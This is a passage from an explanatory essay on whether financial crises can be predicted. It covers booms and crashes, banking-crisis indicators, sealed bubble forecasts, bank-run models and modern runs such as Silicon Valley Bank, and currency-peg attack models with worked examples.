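In a randomly chosen two-year period, the chance of a crash was 14%. A large price rise is therefore a good warning of a crash but, at least up to a rise of 100%, a poor guide to average returns. The negative averages in the last two rows come from so few cases that they could be due to chance. Among the 40 industries whose prices had at least doubled, the 21 that crashed returned −42% over the next two years and the other 19 returned +46%, for an overall average of almost zero.

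This is roughly the pattern that the hazard model predicts, and a crash indicator can evidently work without being profitable to trade on. However, although the 40 industries had an average return of zero over the two years, they returned 10% less than safe government debt. With so few episodes, that shortfall could be due to chance, so the data don't show whether investors were compensated fairly for the risk or far too little.

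Even someone who knew which booms would crash would typically have lost money at first by betting against them. After passing the 100% mark, prices in the 21 industries that crashed rose another 30% on average and took about six months to peak. Computer hardware passed the mark in March 1999 and gained another 113% over 17 months. Shiller drew attention to high American share prices in December 1996, and the market then doubled before it fell.

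Greenwood, Shleifer and You also tested whether other public information could separate the two groups. Booms that crashed tended to have rising volatility, more new shares issued, a sharper acceleration in price and larger gains among young companies. At least five such characteristics predicted returns even after a correction for the number tested. This is the study's strongest evidence against Fama, because it concerns returns as well as crashes. It is still fairly fragile, because the 40 episodes cluster around a few booms, such as 1928–1929 and the late 1990s, and the researchers chose several of the characteristics from accounts of famous bubbles. A second sample of 107 booms in 31 countries, about half of which crashed, gave similar results for volatility and new shares, although many of those booms also coincided.

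### Forecasts of banking crises

The case against prediction is weaker for banking crises, which unfold over years and have no single market price. In *Predictable Financial Crises*, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. They marked a country as overheated if, over the past three years, its business borrowing had grown faster than in 80% of the sample and its share prices had risen faster than in two-thirds of it. They made a similar measure from household borrowing and house prices.

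A crisis began within three years in 45% of cases of business overheating and 37% of household overheating, compared with about 7% in normal times. Within one year, a crisis began in only 13% and 14% of the overheating cases. The United States met the household criterion from 2002 to 2006, before its crisis began in 2007. Of the crises in the sample, 64% followed either kind of overheating within three years. The results were similar when the thresholds used only data available at the time, and when the 2008 crisis was excluded.

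These odds need not imply easy profits. A 45% chance over three years is a hazard of about 20% a year. If a crisis cuts the price of bank shares by 30%, the formula μ = κh implies that the price grows by an extra 6% a year beforehand. An investor who sold American bank shares in 2002 would have missed any such growth for several years. A supervisor who acts early loses much less than a short seller who does. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues conclude that doing nothing makes sense only if false alarms are extremely harmful compared with missed crises.

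However, nobody was publishing this overheating measure in 2002, so its record comes from a time when people could see the underlying figures but had no official warning to react to. Lucas's objection applies if governments now adopt it.

The efficient-market argument also helps explain why Guttal and colleagues, in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, found no slowing of recovery from shocks before market crashes. If a price reliably drifted back towards its trend after a shock, traders could profit by buying after every fall. Their buying would remove the drift, and each shock would then change the price permanently. In the lake model's terms, the recovery rate λ would always be zero, even in calm markets, so it could not fall before a crash. Variability can still rise, as it did in their data. The finding also fits crashes caused by large outside shocks, so it supports the theory only modestly.

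### Forecasts under seal

Researchers who believe they can predict crashes also face the problem that people react to predictions. *The Nasdaq crash of April 2000* considers three outcomes of a public prediction that the market will crash in a given number of weeks. If nobody believes it, the crash comes anyway and the warning is useless. If everybody believes it, panic causes the crash. If just enough people think it may be right, they sell gradually, the bubble deflates, and the forecast looks wrong. *Critical Market Crashes* adds that even if a prediction came true, people would attribute its success to the panic.

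Sornette's group at ETH Zurich avoided this problem by keeping its forecasts secret until their dates had passed, so traders could not react to them beforehand. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009) published only a digital fingerprint of each forecast document, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the text. Six months later the group released the documents, and readers could check that the forecasts were the original ones. The group gave liability, ethics and speculation as its reasons for secrecy, and it promised to reveal failures as well as successes.

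To find bubbles, the group scanned thousands of price series for growth that kept accelerating, with oscillations that became more and more rapid. They fitted a curve with seven adjustable numbers, one of which was the most likely end date, and repeated the fit on many stretches of data to get a range of dates. The first round covered four assets:

| Asset | Range of dates with a stated 90% chance of containing the end | What happened, according to the group |
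|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | 19 October to 17 December 2009 | Growth stopped within the range; an 11% fall came about two weeks after it |
| Euro corporate bonds | 11 October 2009 to 9 February 2010 | Growth had already slowed before the forecast; the largest fall was 0.7% |
| Gold | 13 October 2009 to 7 September 2010 | A 13% fall began within the range |
| Cotton | From 5 December 2009 | A 12% fall began within the range, but the price recovered and the bubble continued |

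Sornette and colleagues counted Brazil and gold as successes, but they had not defined success in advance. The range for gold was almost 11 months long, and a fall of 13% at some point in such a period is not unusual for gold. The group also did not calculate how often randomly chosen dates would have done as well.

In May 2010, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010) sealed forecasts for seven assets, four of them with dates, in a second round of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*. In the third round, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) named 27 assets and gave dates for 25. They later scored each forecast from −1 to 1, on a scale they called "somewhat subjective", and gave the top score to about 15 of the 25 dated forecasts and the bottom score to three. This result is less impressive than it looks, because more than 20 of the 27 assets had a major fall within three days of the last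 data the group used. Many of the successes were therefore the same event, a general fall in markets in mid-November 2010. Some of the date ranges had also begun before the group sealed the forecasts.

The experiment is a good example of how to stop forecasters from rewriting their predictions, but its results are too few and too loosely scored to refute the efficient-market argument. A better score would have shown that past prices contain information that traders overlook. It would not have shown whether the same forecasts would still come true if published, because sealing them prevented the reaction that Fama's argument depends on. To measure that reaction, a group could write many forecasts, publish a random half, seal the rest, and compare how often each half came true.

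## The view that a warning can cause the event: bank runs

Economists' most complete account of how a forecast could cause the panic it predicts is about banks, because a bank promises to repay its depositors on demand but lends most of their money for years.

### One bank with two possible outcomes

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, showed that a bank with sound assets can either prosper or collapse depending on what its depositors expect one another to do. In a simplified version of their model, 100 depositors have each put 1 into a bank and can withdraw it today. The bank has lent the money out. The loans will bring in 120 if the bank holds them for a year, but only 80 if it sells them today. Depositors who wait the year share whatever the bank has then.

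To pay n depositors today, the bank has to sell a fraction n/80 of its loans. The remaining loans bring in 120 × (1 − n/80), which 100 − n people share. So, for up to 80 withdrawals:

payoff from waiting = (120 − 1.5n) / (100 − n)

| Depositors who withdraw today | Each of them gets | Each depositor who waits gets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.17 |
| 40 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 80 | 1 | 0 |
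| 99 | 0.81 on average | 0 |

If depositors expect everyone else to stay, waiting pays 1.20 and withdrawing pays 1, so they stay. If they expect everyone else to run, joining the queue gives them about an 80% chance of getting their money, while waiting gives them nothing, so they run. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning no depositor can do better by acting differently alone. The dividing line is 40 withdrawals, and the bank's loans are equally good on either side.

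Suppose a newspaper predicts that 50 depositors will withdraw today. The article contains no news about the loans, but depositors who believe it expect only 0.90 from waiting, so all 100 withdraw. The warning is self-fulfilling, although it underestimated the number of withdrawals. A prediction of 10 withdrawals would have done no harm, because the other 90 depositors would still have preferred to wait. Diamond and Dybvig include "a negative government forecast" among the things that could start a run, along with a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, and sunspots, which are economists' standard example of an event with no bearing on the bank.

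A newspaper story can start a run even if many readers know it is wrong, because they expect other readers to act on it. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007), a later exposition of the model, gives an example in which 25 of 100 depositors need their money early and a run starts once people expect more than 56 to withdraw. A few private doubts will not shift expectations that far. That takes a public signal, which everyone sees and knows that everyone else sees. Diamond also suggests that a bank should have a large lobby, so that an ordinary queue doesn't reach the street and alarm people walking past.

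Diamond and Dybvig argue that people will deposit money in a bank that is vulnerable to runs as long as they think a run is unlikely enough, since the bank offers them better terms than they could get by holding the assets themselves. However, their model can't be used to calculate how likely a run is, because almost anything can make depositors switch to withdrawing. It also doesn't explain why most warnings don't cause runs, though it does explain how one could.

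### Insurance and suspension

Deposit insurance takes away the reason to run. If the government guarantees every depositor at least 1, waiting never pays less than withdrawing, whatever the newspaper predicts. As long as people believe the guarantee, no run starts and the government pays nothing.

A bank can get a similar result by suspending withdrawals. Suppose it announces that it will stop paying after 30 people have withdrawn. The other 70 will then share 75, or 1.07 each, so nobody who can wait has a reason to queue. But the bank must know how many people really need their money. If 35 do, five of them will go without.

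Insurance usually covers deposits only up to a limit, and it can encourage banks to take more risk, a problem that Diamond and Dybvig acknowledge but leave out of their model. Neither remedy can repair bad loans. If the loans will bring in only 90, the bank cannot repay 100 depositors even if they all wait, and insurance merely passes the loss to the government.

### Weak banks and strong banks

The rival account starts from those bad loans. Let V be what the loans will bring in if the bank holds them, and suppose a quick sale raises two-thirds of V. If V is below 100, the bank is insolvent and each depositor is right to run whatever the others do. If V is 150 or more, the bank could pay everyone today, so nobody needs to run. Expectations alone can decide the outcome only when V is between 100 and 150. The bank's strength still matters in that range, because waiting stops being worthwhile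 at 2 × (V − 100) withdrawals. That is 40 when V is 120, 20 when V is 110 and 4 when V is 102.

The economist Gary Gorton argued in 1988 that American banking panics were largely responses to news of a coming recession. Depositors had good reason to expect losses but could not tell which banks would suffer them, so they sometimes ran on sound banks. On this view, a warning mostly reveals trouble that already exists.

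Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, combine the two accounts. In their model, each depositor has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of V, which results in a single threshold below which depositors run. If the threshold were 115, a bank at 110 would fail in a panic even though it could have repaid everyone, while a bank at 130 would be safe. Weakness therefore determines which banks suffer runs, but some of those banks would have survived if their depositors had not run.

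Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, tested these accounts on 3,984 runs on American banks between 1863 and 1934, when most depositors had no insurance. They used large language models to find reports of runs in old newspapers, then studied the national banks among them, for which they had balance sheets. A run raised a bank's chance of failing that year by 38 percentage points, from a base rate below 1%. Still, most banks survived their runs. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59% of those that suffered a run failed, but few of those in the strongest tenth did.

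Newspapers blamed 53 of the runs in these data on misinformation or confusion, and these are the closest cases to a false warning. Only about six of the banks (11%) failed, and those turned out to be weak or fraudulent. Strong banks survived by paying depositors promptly, borrowing from other banks, or closing for a while so that examiners could check their books. In 28% of the runs that did not end in failure, the bank temporarily suspended withdrawals.

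Other evidence supports this. *Failing Banks* (2026), by the same three economists, finds that simple measures from published accounts predict failures well in data from 1863 to 2024. Liberty Street Economics (2024), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes a test of whether a run could have caused each bank failure before deposit insurance. A run counted as a possible cause only if the bank had lost many deposits, its assets later sold for a fairly high price, and its accounts had not already shown that failure was very likely. More than 80% of failures did not meet these conditions.

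This is strong evidence that rumours rarely destroy healthy banks, at least where banks can suspend withdrawals or help each other, but weaker evidence that warnings do no harm to weak banks. A bank with V at 105 is weak but solvent, and only a run would make it fail. Goldstein and Pauzner's theory also predicts that the failures will be among weak banks, so this pattern doesn't show whether panic caused them or the banks would have collapsed anyway. *Bank Failures* (2026), a review by Correia, Luck and Verner, argues that most failed banks were probably insolvent already, because their assets raised so little afterwards. But a forced sale also lowers what the assets raise, so some of those banks may have looked worse after the run than they were before it.

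Runs can also harm banks that survive them. Their deposits and loans fell by about 7% of their earlier assets, and the effect lasted more than four years, although it was small for strong banks.

### Northern Rock, IndyMac and Silicon Valley Bank

Three modern runs began soon after a public signal. One was at Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender that raised most of its money in financial markets. That funding dried up in August 2007, and on the evening of 13 September the BBC reported that the bank had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Savers queued outside branches the next morning, although the support should have reassured them. Deposit insurance then covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000. The queues faded after the government guaranteed the bank's deposits on 17 September. This fits Diamond and Dybvig's model, because the guarantee did nothing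 to improve the bank's loans. Even so, the BBC's report was true, and professional lenders had pulled their funding a month before savers began to withdraw theirs.

IndyMac was a California mortgage lender with about $19 billion of deposits. In late June 2008, Senator Charles Schumer released a letter to regulators that questioned whether it could survive. Depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion over the next 11 business days, and regulators closed the bank on 11 July. The Office of Thrift Supervision, IndyMac's supervisor, blamed the letter, while Schumer blamed the office for tolerating reckless lending. The withdrawals were only about 7% of deposits, but the failure cost the deposit insurance fund more than $10 billion. House prices kept falling after the closure and added to that loss, but its size suggests that the bank was already insolvent when Schumer released the letter, so the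 letter probably affected when the bank failed more than whether it failed.

The fastest case was Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), whose customers were mostly technology companies and their investors. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023, it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. The announcement was accurate and was meant to show that the bank was dealing with the problem. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, roughly a quarter of all deposits, and the bank expected another $100 billion in withdrawals on 10 March. Regulators closed it that morning. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so most of the money was uninsured, as in Diamond and Dybvig's basic model.

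### How the run spread in March 2023

SVB's closure was also a signal to the customers of other banks. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, used confidential records of payments between American banks to see how those customers responded. They counted a bank as having a run when its net outflow in one day was more than five standard deviations above its normal level. By this measure, 22 banks had runs between 9 and 14 March, although only SVB and Signature Bank failed in that period.

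On the days of the runs, the value of payments leaving these banks was about three times normal, but the number of payments rose by only about 20%. A small number of large depositors must therefore have moved most of the money. The timing also suggests that the announcement of SVB's closure, just before noon New York time on Friday 10 March, prompted withdrawals. At the banks that suffered runs that day, about 90% of the money that left did so after noon, 28 percentage points more than usual.

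Cipriani and colleagues found support for both accounts of runs. The 22 banks that suffered runs had less capital, less cash and more uninsured deposits on average than other banks. But on each measure, a quarter of the banks that escaped were about as weak as the typical bank that suffered a run, or weaker. Runs hit 18 of the 238 banks with publicly traded shares and 4 of the 386 others, and differences in size and finances explained little of this gap. Every depositor can see a falling share price, so depositors may have used it to judge which banks others would leave. But listed banks also get more press coverage and publish more information, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

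On Sunday evening, the government guaranteed all deposits at SVB and Signature, but nineteen other banks still suffered runs on Monday. The guarantee did not formally cover depositors at these other banks, who had to guess whether the government would protect them too. Highly unusual outflows lasted only two days and stopped on 14 March, according to Liberty Street Economics (2024).

Social media may have helped to spread the alarm. Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, measured how much Twitter users had discussed each bank before the run on SVB. The third of banks discussed most lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run than the others, and neither bond losses nor uninsured deposits explained the difference. Banks that were discussed more also tended to lose more uninsured deposits that quarter. In an article about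 the research, Cookson and Schiller add that the number of tweets using SVB's stock market symbol jumped at about 9 a.m. on 9 March, about two and a half hours before the general public began discussing the bank.

The exposure came before the run, so the run cannot have caused it. But the banks that investors discussed most may have had unusually nervous or well-connected customers, who would have withdrawn their money even without Twitter. Share prices are also a poor guide to withdrawals. Cipriani and colleagues found that only nine of the 30 banks whose shares fell by more than 20% suffered a run.

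### Random warnings in the laboratory

In a real run, a warning nearly always contains some news about the bank, so its effect on expectations is hard to isolate. Experimenters can send out warnings that contain no news at all. In *Do Sunspots Matter?* (2014), Jasmina Arifovic and Janet Hua Jiang had volunteers play depositors in a bank-run game. Before each decision, the players saw a random public announcement that predicted how many of them would withdraw. The experimenters also varied the share of players who had to wait for waiting to pay more than withdrawing. (In the example with 100 depositors, this share is 60%.)

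In theory, players could have used the announcement to coordinate in every version of the game, but they responded strongly only in the version where it was hardest to guess what the others would do. This makes sense because a prediction of withdrawals gives little reason to run if waiting would earn more even when few others wait. A meaningless warning can therefore cause a run, but only at a bank that is already close to the dividing line.

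Two other experiments used withdrawals at one bank as the signal for depositors at another. *An Experiment on the Causes of Bank Run Contagions* (Chakravarty, Fonseca and Kaplan, 2014) found that the withdrawals influenced players even when the two banks' finances were independent. *Understanding Bank-Run Contagion* (Brown, Trautmann and Vlahu, 2017) found strong contagion only when players knew that the banks had economic links. All these experiments involve small groups and small sums, so they are better evidence of which conditions favour a run than of how often a real warning would start one.

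### Hours instead of months

The model also explains why a run may give no gradual statistical warning. Suppose three depositors need their money on a typical day, while bad loans slowly reduce V from 120 to 102. The number of withdrawals that would set off a run falls from 40 to 4, but actual withdrawals stay at three. An analyst who can value the loans will see the danger grow, even though someone studying only withdrawals will see no change.

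The payment records from 2023 fit this pattern. In January and February, even the banks with the largest outflows showed nothing unusual. Cipriani and colleagues were not looking for critical slowing down, so the data may have contained a subtler signal, but it would have been hard to find in time. Estimating lag-1 autocorrelation takes dozens of measurements, and daily data from a two-day run provide only two. The Federal Reserve's survey records banks' positions each Wednesday, and the whole run on SVB happened between two surveys.

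The time between signal and failure was about two weeks for IndyMac and less than two days for SVB. On 10 March, some banks were losing deposits within hours of the news. Technology only partly explains the faster runs, since electronic transfers had already made a fast run possible at Continental Illinois in 1984. SVB's customers also had unusually large deposits and talked to one another.

Social media might provide a faster indicator. *Social Media Monitoring to Predict Bank Runs* (2026) examined 160,000 tweets and found that their tone worsened significantly before the runs on SVB and Signature. Two runs are far too few to establish how reliable the indicator would be, and a supervisor who published it could start a run by doing so.

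A bank's accounts are more useful for judging whether it is vulnerable than for predicting when a run will happen. In the data from 1863 to 1934, a ranking based on balance sheets alone placed a bank that was about to fail above one that was not 87% of the time, but it did the same for a bank that was about to suffer a run only 69% of the time. A supervisor who knows which banks are vulnerable can act without knowing when a run will come, for example by making those banks arrange emergency loans in advance. In 2023, the banks that survived runs did so mainly by borrowing, and the typical one borrowed slightly more in the first week than it lost in deposits.

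## Currency crises: why an anticipated collapse comes early and suddenly

A government that fixes its exchange rate makes a promise much like a bank's. Its central bank offers to swap the national currency for foreign currency at a set price, called a peg, but holds only limited foreign reserves. Economists have modelled the collapse of pegs since the late 1970s and shown how foresight changes its timing.

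### A slow drain and a sudden attack

*A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises* (Krugman, 1979) describes a standard pattern in which reserves decline gradually until speculators suddenly buy all that is left, well before the gradual decline would have used them up. Robert Flood and Peter Garber published a linear version of the model in 1984, and *Economic Models of Speculative Attacks and the Drachma Crisis of May 1994* (Flood and Kramer, 1996) derives it step by step.

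In this model, the government covers its budget deficit by borrowing newly created money from the central bank. The money supply M then equals foreign reserves R plus this domestic credit D, which grows by μ a year:

M = R + D

Let s be the price of foreign currency. When s is high, imported goods cost more and people need more money. When people expect s to rise, interest rates go up to compensate savers, and people hold less money because cash pays no interest. In suitable units:

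M = s − α × (expected rise in s per year)

Here α is the sensitivity of money demand to interest rates. While the peg holds, s and M stay constant. Each new unit of credit leaves people with more money than they want, so they exchange it for foreign currency and reserves fall by one unit. Suppose the peg is 100, credit starts at 80 and reserves at r = 20, with μ = 2 and α = 3. Falling by 2 a year, the reserves would last ten years.

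Traders compare the peg with the shadow rate, the exchange rate that would rule if the reserves were gone. Money would then consist only of credit, and s would rise by μ a year, so D = s − αμ and

shadow rate = D + αμ

| Year | Credit | Reserves | Shadow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 86 |
| 5 | 90 | 10 | 96 |
| 7, just before the attack | 94 | 6 | 100 |
| 7, just after the attack | 94 | 0 | 100 |
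| 8 | 96 | 0 | 102 |

Speculators who attacked in year 5 would pay 100 for foreign currency worth only 96. If they all waited until year 8, it would be worth 102, and anyone who bought just before the others would make an instant profit. Everyone would therefore try to go first, which moves the attack back to year 7, when the shadow rate equals the peg. Reserves at that moment are αμ, so

attack date = r/μ − α

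With these numbers, the collapse comes at 20/2 − 3 = 7, when traders take the remaining 6 at once. That 6 is the amount of money people no longer want to hold once the currency starts losing value.

If nobody looked ahead, the reserves would last until year 10, and the exchange rate would then jump from 100 to 106. Traders who foresee the jump act early, as they did with the share that was due to fall on Friday. But the central bank is holding the exchange rate fixed, so the sudden change happens in the reserves, which drop all at once instead of declining slowly.

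A public forecast of an attack in year 7 would be correct, because no trader could gain by moving earlier or later. But news about policy can change the date. Suppose that in year 5 a leaked budget shows that credit will grow by 4 a year from then on. The shadow rate rises at once from 96 to 102 (90 + 3 × 4), and traders attack the same day. If credit had grown by 4 while traders still expected 2, the attack would have come in year 6.

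Changes in reserves do little to help an analyst predict the collapse. If credit is also subject to random shocks, reserves follow a random walk with a steady downward drift, and their monthly changes look the same in year 6 as in year 1. The analyst has to compare the level of reserves with αμ, which requires an estimate of α.

The standard model also fits poorly with how central banks behave. They usually sterilise attacks, creating new money to replace the money speculators hand in. In the example, M would then stay at 100 after an attack and the shadow rate would be 106 from the start, so the peg would collapse immediately. Flood, Garber and Kramer (1995), in *Collapsing Exchange Rate Regimes*, concluded that the model fails when attacks are sterilised, and built a version based on investors' choices between domestic and foreign assets. Garber and Svensson (1994), in *The Operation and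 Collapse of Fixed Exchange Rate Regimes*, observed that evidence had done little to shape models of speculative attacks.

### When belief makes the defence too costly

Krugman's peg is doomed because the government's budget is incompatible with it. Maurice Obstfeld's *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises* (1986) showed that a peg that could last forever may also collapse. Suppose a government balances its budget while the peg lasts, but would start creating 2 units of credit a year if the peg broke. Credit is 95 and reserves are 5. If nobody attacks, reserves stay at 5 indefinitely. If traders attack, the shadow rate is 101 (95 + 3 × 2), so they make a profit. With credit of 80 and reserves of 20, the shadow rate would be only 86 and the attackers would lose. Low reserves make this peg vulnerable to collapse but not certain to.

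In Obstfeld's later models, the government can keep the peg but must decide whether doing so is worthwhile. Suppose foreign interest rates are 5% and any devaluation would be 15%. Lenders who expect no devaluation accept 5%, while lenders who are sure of one within a year want 20%. A government that will tolerate rates of up to 12% keeps the peg in the first case and abandons it in the second, so either belief proves correct, as in a bank run. The government devalues if lenders put the probability of devaluation above about 47%. A published warning that raises their estimate from 40% to 50% would push the interest rate from 11% to 12.5% and cause the devaluation.

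High interest rates can also defeat an attack. In May 1994, Greece was about to lift its last controls on short-term capital movements, and currency dealers openly predicted a crisis. The Bank of Greece spent about $1 billion in a week, a quarter of its liquid reserves. It then raised its overnight penalty rate to 185% a year, or about half a percent a day. By mid-June the drachma had more than recovered its losses against the dollar. Flood and Kramer suggest that the attack began because removing the controls made speculation cheap, and failed because the central bank made it expensive again.

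### How private doubts produce a single threshold

Obstfeld's models do not determine which belief traders will hold. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, attributed this indeterminacy to the assumption that all traders know exactly the same facts. They distinguish three kinds of peg. An unstable peg falls even if nobody attacks it. One that is "ripe for attack" falls only if enough traders sell. If a stable peg were abandoned, the currency would drop too little for an attack to cover its cost.

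In Morris and Shin's model, each trader has a slightly different private estimate of the economy's strength. Traders with very bad estimates are sure the peg is unstable, so they sell whatever the others do. A trader with a somewhat better estimate knows that many others may have very bad ones, expects them to sell, and sells too. Likewise, traders with very good estimates are sure the peg is stable and don't sell, which leads traders with somewhat worse estimates not to sell either. Morris and Shin proved that this leaves a single threshold of strength below which the peg collapses, like the one for banks in Goldstein and Pauzner's model.

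When the private estimates are very accurate, the threshold has a simple form. Measure the currency by what it would be worth abroad without the peg:

value at the threshold = pegged value − 2 × cost of attacking

A trader exactly at the threshold thinks the peg has an even chance of falling, so half the gain from a collapse must equal the cost of attacking. If the pegged value is 100 and an attack costs 5, traders attack only when the currency would fall below 90. At 92, nobody attacks, even though they would all profit from a joint attack. Raising the cost to 6 lowers the threshold to 88.

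The result depends on doubts about what other people know. Suppose a peg is unstable when the economy's strength is 30 or less, and each trader's estimate of that strength is accurate to within 1. A trader whose estimate is 34 knows that the peg is not unstable, and knows that everyone else knows it. But another trader's estimate may be 32, and that trader may worry that a third has an estimate of 30 and cannot rule out a strength of 29. Morris and Shin conclude that news can start a crisis even if no trader thinks it contains real information about the economy.

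They therefore recommend prominent public announcements. They think the Clinton administration's $40 billion rescue package for the Mexican peso worked more through its publicity than through its size. But in their own model, if an announcement makes the economy's exact strength common knowledge, both outcomes become possible again for every peg that is ripe for attack.

### More accurate warnings and less predictable results

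How accurate an announcement must be to have this effect depends on what traders know privately. Metz (2003), in *Private and Public Information in Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises*, studies a model in which each trader has a private estimate of the economy's strength and the central bank publishes another. The peg collapses if the share of traders who attack is at least as large as the strength, so pegs with a strength between 0 and 1 are ripe for attack. Precision is 1 divided by the square of the typical error. There is always a single threshold unless

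public precision > √(2π × private precision)

Above this limit there may be several outcomes, depending on what the central bank announces. If private estimates are typically wrong by 0.1, private precision is 100 and the limit is about 25, which corresponds to a public error of 0.2. A public estimate can therefore be less accurate than the private ones and still make several outcomes possible again.

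The next table applies Metz's equation to private errors of 0.1, assuming that an attack costs half what a successful attack pays. The peg falls if the true strength is below the threshold.

| Typical error of the public estimate | Threshold if the estimate is 0.5 | Threshold if the estimate is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 0.15 | 0.02, 0.50 or 0.98 | 0.07, 0.24 or almost 1 |

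If an economy's true strength is 0.6, the public estimate is 0.5 and the public error is 0.25, an analyst who knew these values could be sure that the peg would survive. With an error of 0.15, the peg survives if traders settle on either of the lower thresholds and falls if they settle on the highest. The more accurate estimate makes the result less predictable because traders rely on it so heavily that their beliefs become alike. Each can then guess what the others will do, so they can coordinate on attacking or holding back.

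Even with a single threshold, the accuracy of public information affects the likelihood of a crisis. As the public error falls from 0.50 to 0.25, the threshold rises from 0.52 to 0.66 if the public estimate of the economy is weak (0.4), and falls from 0.48 to 0.34 if the estimate is strong (0.6). Metz finds that more precise public information generally makes a crisis more likely when the economy is weak and less likely when it is strong. More precise private information has the opposite effect. In the model, the central bank must choose how accurate its statistics will be before it learns the state of the economy, so it cannot publish precise statistics only in good years.

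Hellwig shows in *Public Information, Private Information and the Multiplicity of Equilibrium* that several outcomes can remain possible even when all information is nearly perfect, as long as some useful information is public. Galvão and Shalders (2019) argue in *Self-Fulfilling Crises and Central Bank Communication* that a central bank that knows more than traders should send one of only two messages, which keeps the outcome unique. Their argument favours a simple alert over a detailed index.

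A central bank can't keep all public information vague, however, because market prices also reveal what traders know. In *Crises and Prices* (2006), Angeletos and Werning let traders trade an asset before deciding whether to attack. The asset's price reflects their combined private estimates, with some error from random changes in supply. When the errors in private estimates halve, the error in the price falls to a quarter of its previous size, because traders also bet more heavily on what they know.

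Suppose the typical private error is 0.2 and the price's error is 0.4. The price's error is then above its limit of about 0.28, so there is one threshold. If the private error falls to 0.1, the limit falls to 0.2, but the price's error falls to 0.1, which is below the limit, so several outcomes become possible. In Morris and Shin's model, better private information would have preserved the single threshold.

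The effect depends on how closely the price tracks the economy's strength. If the asset's value also depends on unrelated things, very accurate private information can bring back the single threshold. Angeletos and Werning also show that, even when the outcome is unique, less noise can make a peg's survival depend more on the random part of the price. They cite Argentina, where peso forward prices and bank deposits deteriorated publicly throughout 2001, before the crisis. Forward prices are widely used as warning indicators, but in this model they also help traders coordinate.

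### Messages and defences that respond

In most of these models, the government waits while traders decide. In two recent papers, the other players can respond. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) studies a political regime that falls if enough citizens protest, a problem structured like a currency attack. The regime and an opposition leader both know the regime's strength and can spend resources to shift citizens' estimates of it. Neither does so when the outcome is certain, so they send messages only when the regime's strength is intermediate.

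The paper also concludes that a regime close to collapse stays silent while the opposition speaks. This is doubtful, because in its solution for the case where the burden of protesting is half the value of success, both sides make the same positive effort. Citizens in the model also take every message at face value, whereas currency traders are likely to discount a finance minister's promise not to devalue.

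*Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection* (Lukyanov and Yosifov, 2026) adds a large investor who wants the peg to survive and can secretly support it during the attack. Support is costly, so the investor provides it only when it has a good chance of changing the result. If traders expect a lot of support, they attack only when they estimate that conditions are very bad. This widens the range of cases in which support would decide the outcome, so the investor is more willing to provide it. If traders expect no support, they attack more readily, that range narrows, and the investor stays out. Several outcomes can therefore become possible again without any public signal.

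The paper proves that one set of numbers, constructed rather than taken from a real currency, produces exactly three outcomes of the kind it studies. An undefended peg falls if its strength is below about 0.004 in the first outcome, 0.044 in the second and 0.081 in the third, so the outcomes differ only for very weak pegs. A 2021 model by Ole Jann and Christoph Schottmüller also has a secret defence, but it has only one outcome once there are enough potential attackers. Hidden support can therefore make a crisis harder to predict, but does not always do so.

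### Sterling in 1992

In October 1990, Britain joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), whose members kept their currencies within set bands against one another. By the summer of 1992, Britain was in recession, while Germany kept interest rates high to contain inflation after reunification. On the evening of 15 September, the press reported a remark by Helmut Schlesinger, the head of the German central bank, suggesting that more currencies might come under pressure. The next day, the Bank of England bought huge amounts of pounds, and the government raised interest rates from 10% to 12% and announced a further rise to 15%. Traders kept selling, and Britain left the ERM that evening.

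Krugman's model fits this case poorly, because the British government had not spent years financing a deficit with new money and draining its reserves as a result. Obstfeld's later models fit better. The government could have defended the pound with even higher interest rates, but unemployment was about 10% and many households had variable-rate mortgages, so traders had good reason to doubt that it would accept such rates for long. After leaving the Exchange Rate Mechanism, it cut interest rates to 6% by January 1993.

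The timing is harder to explain, because Morris and Shin cite evidence that the ERM had been vulnerable to attack for at least two years. In their model, the attack could have come when the economy weakened past the threshold, or when Schlesinger's remark changed what traders thought others believed. Nobody measured those beliefs, so we cannot tell which explanation is right. The French franc also came under attack that September, but it kept its parity. France had lower inflation than Britain, which suggests that fundamentals affected which pegs fell, although the franc also had strong German support.

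### The record of reserves as an indicator

Reserves should give the most useful warning in crises of Krugman's type. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (1998), found that large falls in reserves gave some warning, but that an overvalued exchange rate was a more reliable sign. Reserves can also mislead. In Greece they had generally been rising before the attack of May 1994, and the extra cost of buying foreign currency for future delivery, which reflects expected losses on the drachma, had fallen over the preceding months. Published reserves can greatly overstate what a central bank is able to spend. Before Thailand let its currency float in July 1997, its central bank had quietly promised most of its reserves to buyers in forward contracts.

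Whether publishing a reserve-based warning is safe depends on the type of peg. Suppose an official alarm sounds whenever reserves fall to 10. In the first example, reserves reach 10 in year 5, when attackers would still lose 4 on every unit they bought. The alarm therefore does no harm, and it gives the government two years to change its budget. In Obstfeld's example, with reserves of 5, an attack is already profitable if enough traders join it, and the same alarm could signal them to attack.

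## The view that a correct public warning is possible

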